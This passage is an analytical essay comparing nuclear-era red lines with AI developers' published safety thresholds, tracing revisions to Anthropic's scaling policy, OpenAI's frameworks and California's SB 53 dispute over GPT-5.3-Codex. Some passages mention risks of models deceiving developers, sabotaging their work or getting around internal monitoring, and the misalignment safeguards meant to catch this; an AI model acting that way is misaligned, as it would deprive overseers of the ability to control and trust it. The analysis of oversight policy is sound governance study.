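| Imprecise: people can disagree about what crosses it | Israel's promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons | "Meaningful uplift" |
| Incomplete: another route leads to the same result | Warheads under SALT I | Computing done after training |
| Hard to verify: a crossing may go unseen | The weight of Italian cruisers | A developer's private test results |

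In 1968, while negotiating to buy American fighter jets, Israel repeated its promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. When American officials asked what "introduce" meant, Israel's ambassador suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count. The United States went on to sell Israel the jets. Specialists also have no clear agreement on what would put a country at the nuclear threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Possible markers include enriching uranium above 20% and experimenting with bomb components.

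*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) tested the theory on the Berlin blockade, the Cuban missile crisis and every land grab since 1918. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a gray area, meaning an island between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. States gained territory far more often by seizing it than by threatening a neighbor into giving it up.

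The two-thirds figure needs a comparison that is hard to make, because gray areas are where countries have disputes in the first place and might attract land grabs even if no one were exploiting a weak red line. But taking them carries a low risk of war. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only one, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, led to war.

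Altman warns that a clear declared policy is "no panacea" and that the best tool is often a physical tripwire, such as the Western troops stationed in Berlin. The Soviet Union could not have pushed those troops aside without attacking them. AI developers might get a somewhat similar effect by building safeguards before they need them. If the security team and its systems are already in place, nobody has to decide at the last minute whether a slight breach of a threshold justifies the expense.

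### Should a red line be vague?

Some strategists prefer to leave a red line unclear, because an opponent who knows exactly where it is also knows how far it can safely go. Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, observed that the Obama administration had said Iran must not acquire a nuclear weapon but had not defined what acquiring one meant. This kept the administration's options open and meant it would not have to go to war over a technicality. Gordon, in a Times of Israel blog post, suggested that hints of unspecified "existential means" might deter Iran more than any red line would.

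In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations. Officials and analysts took it to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%. Iran stayed below that amount by converting some of its stock into a form used in reactor fuel. The line seems to have limited the stockpile, but it didn't cover centrifuges, and Iran kept installing them, which would let it enrich uranium faster later.

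A declared line can also hurt the state that draws it. The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) criticized the United States and Israel for repeatedly moving their red lines, which it said ruined their credibility with Iran and the Gulf states. A government with a vague line avoids this problem because nobody can prove the line has moved.

Vague red lines have their own dangers, however. In August 2012, President Obama warned Syria that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would change his calculations, but he didn't say how many that meant. Syrian forces carried out several small chemical attacks over the following months, which American intelligence didn't publicly confirm until June 2013. That August, a much larger attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. Syria might have done the same after a clearer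 warning, but the loose wording gave it room to test the American response. Syria later agreed to give up its declared stockpile under the threat of American strikes, so the red line achieved something even though the United States didn't enforce it by force.

A state can specify what it forbids without specifying how it will respond. In September 1962, President Kennedy named the weapons that the Soviet Union must not put in Cuba, including offensive missiles, but said only that otherwise "the gravest issues would arise". The warning failed because Soviet missiles were already on their way, but it let Kennedy choose a blockade over an air strike without breaking his word. Similarly, when states threatened economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000, they specified their demand in 74% of cases but the consequences in only 47%. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often, but the wording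 may not be the reason, since states may find it easier to be specific when they are asking for something small.

For AI, the value of ambiguity depends largely on who is left uncertain. Ambiguity helps a state because it keeps an opponent guessing. But when a developer promises to act if its model provides "meaningful uplift", the promise restrains the developer itself, so the vagueness deters no one and leaves customers, regulators and the public guessing. A regulator can make better use of ambiguity. The European Commission can also designate models below its compute threshold, so a company that stays just under the threshold can't be sure it will avoid designation.

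### Who bargains and who checks

Treaty limits come out of bargaining between rivals, and each side has a reason to reject a number that wouldn't constrain the other. Rivals can still leave out weapons they both want to build, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with MIRVs in SALT I. But the Soviet Union did have to accept a limit on silos that it would never have chosen alone. An AI developer that sets its own capability threshold doesn't have to negotiate it with a rival.

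Rivals also check each other's compliance, and they have become much better at it since 1922. The Washington treaty relied on what each government reported, and some lied by 10% or more. American and Soviet satellites could count silos. In Iran, inspectors measured the uranium on site, so the government couldn't quietly decide that it was still below 300 kilograms. An AI developer with an ambiguous test result usually can decide that it is still below its threshold. Its competitors would have a motive to expose a threshold crossing it missed, but they can't see its internal tests.

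The Iranian limits also rested on physics. Specialists can estimate the time to a bomb reasonably well from a country's stockpile and centrifuges, so negotiators could start from one year and work back to limits on the stockpile's size and enrichment. Stelling and colleagues want AI developers to work back from a tolerable risk in the same way. No one yet has a comparable way to turn a score on a biology test into a probability of mass casualties, so a developer's number would involve much more judgment.

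Finally, treaties let countries withdraw. The American briefing notes on SALT I included the reassurance that the United States could leave the treaty on missile defenses if its retaliatory forces came under threat, and it left in June 2002. The clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a competitor served a similar purpose. But a country leaving the missile defense treaty had to give six months' notice and explain its reasons, whereas under California's SB 53 a developer can change its framework first and justify the change afterward.

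## What happened to AI developers' own thresholds after they were published?

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The versions form an unusually full record of how a developer treats its thresholds after publishing them. Anthropic made its tests less specific and dropped its most demanding promise. But it also added thresholds, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards before they knew that a model needed them.

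### From fixed tests to an argument

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic chose the tests for its thresholds in advance. A model that crossed a threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Version 2.0, from October 2024, dropped the fixed tests and several other specifics. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons.

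| | September 2023 | October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Specified in advance | Anthropic must argue that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
| Longest interval between tests | Three months | Six months | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough testing |
| Safety margin | Room for a sixfold increase in scale | An informal estimate of how further progress would change the results | The science is too immature to set a precise margin |
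| Model can replicate and adapt on its own | Triggers stronger safeguards | Triggers more tests and faster preparation | The original level of ability didn't justify the stronger safeguards |

In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had fallen short of the first version of its policy in four ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

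The lapses were small, and Anthropic reported them itself, but they suggest how publishing a precise rule can lead to a looser one. The dates show that a test was three days late, but nobody can prove that an informal estimate is inadequate. A company can avoid another lapse by improving its work or relaxing the rule, and Anthropic did some of both.

SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after Anthropic revised its framework. It objected that the company had moved from measurable thresholds toward qualitative ones, so outsiders had to trust the company's judgment.

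Fixed tests would have become outdated. Anthropic (2026) reported in its announcement of version 3.0 that, by February 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, but it still couldn't tell whether they were dangerous. The 2024 revision made the threshold vaguer but, in at least one important situation, stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was safely below a threshold, so an ambiguous result counted against releasing the model without stronger safeguards.

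### Safeguards before certainty

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though it hadn't established that the model could give such people significant help.

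The evidence of risk stayed unclear. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, wrote nine months later that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after paying for a large randomized trial. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available. If Anthropic had waited for proof before adding the safeguards, it might have released several generations of models without them.

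OpenAI has taken similar precautions. In February 2026 it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the "High" level for cybersecurity, without definitive evidence. A watchdog group disputed whether OpenAI then applied every safeguard it had promised. In August 2026 OpenAI took a precautionary approach to "Critical", the highest level in its framework.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the cost model described earlier, in which a developer declares a crossing only when it has to. But they fit the prediction that developers will readily declare one when safeguards are ready and easy to apply. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and that the criticism for wrongly denying it would amount to a loss of 40. Denying it then has an expected loss of 20. If the safeguards are ready and applying them means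 a loss of 10, the developer does better to apply them. If the threshold requires a pause that would mean a loss of 200, the developer has a strong reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it.

Anthropic says it could apply the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. On May 14, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it had also made them easier to apply by narrowing the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier list left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, while the new one left out all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

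Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's restrictions, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly changed the risk. This is plausible for biological weapons. But Karnofsky also wrote that protecting models from technically sophisticated employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available, and that people at the company had disagreed about whether the standard required it. Anthropic left the threshold in place, but it weakened one of the safeguards the threshold triggered just before those safeguards were needed.

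### What the public promise helped to build

Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) on these topics better than they would have without the policy or something very much like it.

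He says much of the difficulty was organizational. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to use the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A stated goal, backed by the company's leadership, gave the officer responsible for the policy a reason to involve them all.

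A private goal might have had most of the same effects. Publication seems to have mattered more after May 2025, when Anthropic wrote a public report explaining why it thought its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says when staff later considered weakening a safeguard, someone would often point out that they'd have to explain it in the next update. This made people more careful, though it didn't forbid any particular change.

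Karnofsky is less sure that Anthropic chose the right goals. The policy emphasized the theft of model weights, so security staff worked on a few conspicuous measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. He considers these limits a reasonable bet but worries that ordinary security improvements, which protect against many more kinds of attack, got too little attention. He is also uncertain whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth all the effort.

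Karnofsky helped invent policies of this kind in 2023, so he has an interest in finding that they worked. There is also no similar company without a policy to compare against. Still, his account is specific about who did what, and he acknowledges that some of the effort may have been misplaced.

### "Enormous" pressure

The next safeguards would have been far more demanding. Anthropic had never fully defined them, but according to Karnofsky, people generally understood that the higher thresholds for weapons and AI research would require protecting its models from theft by state-backed attackers. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has concluded that the strongest security level it defines isn't currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

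Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models heavily enough to have a similar effect.

Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. But he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

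This is the most direct testimony available about how a published threshold can affect the people who decide whether a model has crossed it. Employees rarely admit publicly that their company's risk assessments were under such pressure. But Karnofsky was also defending a revision he had promoted for a year, and the pressure was one of his main arguments for it. His statement that nobody gave in is harder to rely on, because people aren't good at noticing when an incentive has affected their own judgment.

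Other evidence from that month suggests that the calls were at least close. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's first threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. That conclusion could still be correct, so the review doesn't show that the model had crossed the threshold.

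### The end of the pause commitment

Two weeks after the statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research institute GovAI.

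| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | Not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Removed |
| First AI research threshold | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Removed |
| Second AI research threshold | A model can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
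| Duty at the AI research threshold | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Anthropic pursues its own published safety goals and recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" |
| Security against theft by states | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |

Version 3.0 also stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons and added a category for sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had. It promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months.

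Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected and that governments had been slow to act. The company considered defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found such a change harder to detect than the one it made.

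The timing fits the prediction that companies loosen a threshold as their models get close to it. Anthropic removed the first AI research threshold 14 days after saying that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. However, Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, so it wasn't a sudden reaction to one model. Anthropic had also already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These covered some of what the old threshold would have required, so removing it reduced the company's obligations by less than the wording suggests.

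The pause commitment is a clearer case. Anthropic dropped it before having to honor it, mainly because its leaders expected to reach the thresholds without the required safeguards. Karnofsky wanted to make the change early because he thought abandoning a promise at the last moment would encourage other companies to do the same.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their view, it could pause and fall behind, keep the commitment but use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop the commitment openly. They prefer the third option, partly because the second would encourage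 Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.

Their preference for honesty is persuasive if the promise to pause was unlikely to affect what Anthropic did. But they also argue that the promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and a commitment can do that even if the company never pauses. They point out that if Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable in a risk report and then justifies the release anyway, the reaction won't be the same as to a broken promise. They think Anthropic could have replaced the pause with firmer promises it could keep, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the most capable models. Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

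### A threshold that became easier to admit crossing

Anthropic revised the surviving AI research threshold twice more. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold referred to doubling the rate at which AI improves, not doubling researchers' productivity. This is a higher bar, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, a company would make two normal years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

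In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed just because AI had doubled the pace of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. The pace must also be double the fastest extended rate that the company saw before AI contributed significantly. For example, if other factors would have cut progress to half its earlier pace, and AI's help kept it steady, Anthropic would not count this as a crossing. Its reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and in this case progress might just continue at a steady pace.

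That reason is coherent, and the longer definition is more precise than the original, but it also requires more judgment from the company. The company has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and decide whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the difference.

Within months, the acceleration was very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put it at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that figures in the unredacted version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at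 both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's wider study of Anthropic estimated that AI was improving at about twice its earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study and the policy together and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Numbers had made the definition more precise, but it was still unclear whether Anthropic had met it.

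On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. It did so in a revised filing for a sale of shares. In the original filing, dated October 26, Anthropic had stated that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but it removed that sentence from the revision. On November 9, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold itself. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and the public can't see the forecasts behind the decision.

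This threshold is close to the second AI research threshold in the old policy. Karnofsky thought that declaring the old threshold crossed would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. By November 2026, crossing the new threshold led instead to a list of projects, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior. Anthropic declared the new threshold crossed less than nine months after removing the stricter consequence, and before its current models had clearly met the definition.

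That sequence supports Karnofsky's argument that a company will assess its models more candidly if an unwelcome answer has milder consequences. A news item on Webull provides a little more evidence for this. It reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its existing arguments would probably still support the lower rating.

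But Anthropic's models had also become more capable, METR had published its findings five days before the declaration, and a company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a known risk. Any of these might have led Anthropic to declare the crossing even under the old policy.

Anthropic then slowed down somewhat. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

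Anthropic's plan for this threshold didn't require the delay. So removing the pause commitment didn't stop the company from slowing down, although six weeks is much shorter than the pause, possibly of years, that Karnofsky had feared.

### OpenAI and the others

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels and removed persuasion, which it said it would deal with through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

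The lower tiers had placed few demands on OpenAI, which could release a model rated medium or below, but they were still useful to readers. For example, OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, which suggested that the model was closest to High in that area. Without those tiers, outsiders learn less about a model until OpenAI decides that it has reached High.

Removing persuasion was a larger change, because a dangerous ability to persuade people would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI hadn't reported a model at the High level for persuasion, so there is less reason than in Anthropic's case to suspect that it made the change because a model was about to cross the threshold. It may instead have decided that other policies suited this risk better.

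By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The two companies compete closely, so competition alone can't explain why one dropped its threshold for this kind of risk while the other added one. xAI's June 2026 revision was the clearest change from numeric to verbal thresholds. Its new wording came from the EU's Code of Practice, so regulation is at least as likely an explanation as public criticism of the old numbers.

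### When a rival's behavior changes the promise

A competitor clause lets a developer change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. Anthropic has had one since 2023, though the clause has changed a great deal. OpenAI added one in April 2025.

| Policy | What activates the clause | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless "bad actor" is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen them |
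| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may loosen them |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may loosen them |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its closest rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic must strengthen them, and delay its models if necessary |
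| Anthropic, 2026 | A rival has a significantly better safeguard that costs no more to copy | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it |

The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards only in an extreme emergency. A year later, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards was enough. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI said that if it adjusted its safeguards in response to another developer, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

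Williams and Freund explain that before version 3.0, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could lower them if rivals did less. Version 3.0 promises weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if rivals do more or if it is far enough ahead.

The two stronger promises apply to models that can dramatically accelerate research, so they have become more relevant since November. But one applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. The other applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can show that it has contained the risk. Neither applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

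Both kinds of clause allow a developer to make judgments that suit it. The older clauses give a developer that wants to move faster a reason to believe that its rivals are careless, and the newer ones give it a reason to doubt the evidence that they are careful. Rivals keep much of that evidence secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often be unable to tell whether a clause applies.

The promise to match a better safeguard is easier to keep, since it requires evidence about only one competitor. It could spread improvements through the industry, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy it. But it doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival, and Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to catch up. The promise also works only if developers reveal enough about their safeguards for others to recognize a better one.

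### How much was due to publication?

New knowledge is a good explanation for some of these revisions. Anthropic learned that quick biology tests become uninformative, that its original threshold for autonomous replication was too low to justify stronger safeguards, and that "doubling progress" could mean two different things. A company with a private policy would have had good reason to make the same corrections.

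The best explanation for the end of Anthropic's pause commitment is that it faced competition while its models were nearing the thresholds. The safeguards became more expensive as they became more demanding, and rivals were close enough to benefit from any delay. Publishing the thresholds didn't create either problem, but it made crossing one harder to admit, because people would have expected Anthropic to do what it had promised.

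Publication probably also delayed the revision, because a company can drop a private rule without this kind of argument. Karnofsky describes the process as long and effortful, and complains that many people had come to treat the policy as untouchable. The old text had always allowed exceptions, but he says Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

One benefit of publication was that other companies could copy the thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies later introduced similar classifiers for biological risks. They might have done so anyway as their own models became more capable. Amodei describes how public commitments put pressure on rivals through hiring. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says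 those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A strict threshold would then help a company hire, a benefit the cost model leaves out, but only if good candidates can recognize a strict threshold and care about it.

The effect on where a developer first sets its thresholds is harder to observe, because developers don't publish the thresholds they would have set in private. Karnofsky comes closest to describing it. He had thought of the 2023 policy as a first attempt that the company would improve, and was frustrated when people treated later changes as dishonorable. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design if he had expected that reaction.

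## Does legal force make developers state their thresholds more vaguely?

California's SB 53 made large developers' voluntary safety frameworks enforceable in January 2026. The state's Attorney General can check a precise promise more easily than a vague one, so companies might prefer to make vaguer promises. There is little evidence from the first year. In the framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI kept most of its thresholds about as exact as before but was much less specific about what it would do after a model crossed them.

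### What SB 53 penalizes

If a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement that the law bans, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Nobody else can sue for these penalties.

The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the text on Counsel Stack has no similar exemption for a developer that breaks its framework by honest mistake. Suppose a framework promises tests every three months and the company finishes a round three days late, as Anthropic once did under its voluntary policy. Even if the company admits the delay and so misleads no one, it has still broken its framework. The same delay probably wouldn't have broken a promise to test "at appropriate intervals".

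Developers can also easily avoid breaching a precise promise, because the law lets them change a framework before releasing a model and gives them 30 days to justify the change. A later change can't excuse an earlier breach, but a company that foresees a breach can change the wording first.

The fines are small for companies of this size. One maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the law's $500 million cutoff, and a smaller share for larger companies. An investigation, or a finding that the company broke its safety promises, could do much more damage.

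### The first dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to pass the company's internal thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests, which cover hacking competitions, flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. It succeeded in 80% of the simulated attack scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

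Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at this level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI had applied the separate safeguards against misuse by customers.

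The dispute was over a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists each threshold, the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and gives no other condition.

The risk column describes two dangers, criminals automating more attacks and a model getting around OpenAI's own monitoring. The framework describes the second as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

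The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, as requiring misalignment safeguards for every model rated High for cybersecurity that OpenAI used widely inside the company. OpenAI answered that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. The safeguards column already contains conditions, such as "external deployment" for the protections against misuse, so OpenAI could have added autonomy there if it had wanted it to be a condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also said that the text didn't look ambiguous. OpenAI's reading does have some support, because the misalignment safeguards seem to address only the second danger, and the framework doesn't list them for a model rated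 High in biology, where that danger doesn't appear.

Another table in the framework makes this less clear. It lists long-range autonomy as a research subject, with a "potential response" of requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any main category. GPT-5.3-Codex was High in two, so this sentence, read on its own, would require a report. But OpenAI could reply that the whole entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

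### Two standards of proof

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, OpenAI still had to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and it admitted having no robust tests or thresholds for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

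Outside testers found evidence on both sides. The US government's testing center found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI used a different standard of proof for each ability. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but for autonomy it was satisfied that the model hadn't demonstrated the ability. Its protections against misuse were ready, but by its own account, its monitoring of internal use wasn't good enough to support a formal safeguards report, because the monitoring reviewed the model's activity afterward and couldn't prevent harm. The cost model described earlier would predict this difference, although OpenAI may also have sincerely believed that the model wasn't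 very autonomous.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. OpenAI maintained it had complied and promised to state the autonomy condition more explicitly in future versions. In August it said it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

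If OpenAI adds the condition, its promise will become clearer but weaker than the 2025 text read literally. Legal pressure can therefore make a promise more precise without making it stricter. The vague wording had been a problem for OpenAI because critics could read it as requiring more than the company intended.

### A separate framework for regulators

It was also uncertain which document the law required OpenAI to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* designates itself as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including where the company's practices go beyond the law.

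The Frontier Governance Framework is undated. If it was already in force in February, the state would have had more trouble treating a breach of the Preparedness Framework as a breach of SB 53. The state could have pointed out that OpenAI describes its practices in both documents "together", or argued that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. But neither argument is as simple as showing that a company broke the framework it designated.

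| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| High cyber threshold | A model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | Nearly the same wording |
| Critical cyber threshold | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | The same wording |
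| Response at the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy the model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
| Misalignment safeguards for internal use | Required at the High cyber level | No specific requirement |
| Highest threshold for AI self-improvement | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No figure |

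The two cyber thresholds are about equally exact in both documents, as are the main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The law made OpenAI promise more in two respects. The Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller harms, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them, and it adds manipulation as a risk, though it describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

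The newer document is weaker on what happens after a model crosses a threshold. It omits the pledge to halt development and the rule that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI promises to keep risk within "acceptable levels" and to include "appropriate safety margins", but gives no value for either. It also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, but doesn't promise to keep doing so.

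The best example of a dropped number is the one for self-improvement. The older framework defines a generation of progress by comparison with the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, and requires the faster pace to last several months. An outsider could at least argue about whether OpenAI had reached that threshold. The newer framework describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring, which would be harder to test.

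The law may not explain all these differences. SB 53 doesn't require a company to promise a pause, so a document written to meet its minimum requirements would probably leave one out even if OpenAI didn't fear being sued. The Frontier Governance Framework is only a summary of what OpenAI gives European regulators, who may see more exact limits. OpenAI also didn't withdraw the Preparedness Framework when it published the Frontier Governance Framework, so it still had a public pledge to halt.

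Anthropic also keeps separate legal and voluntary documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law. Here too, the legal document covered a wider range of risks, because it included cyberattacks, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy then had no formal threshold. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the voluntary policy. Legal liability is a poor explanation for that change, because Anthropic had already moved its legal commitments to the compliance framework.

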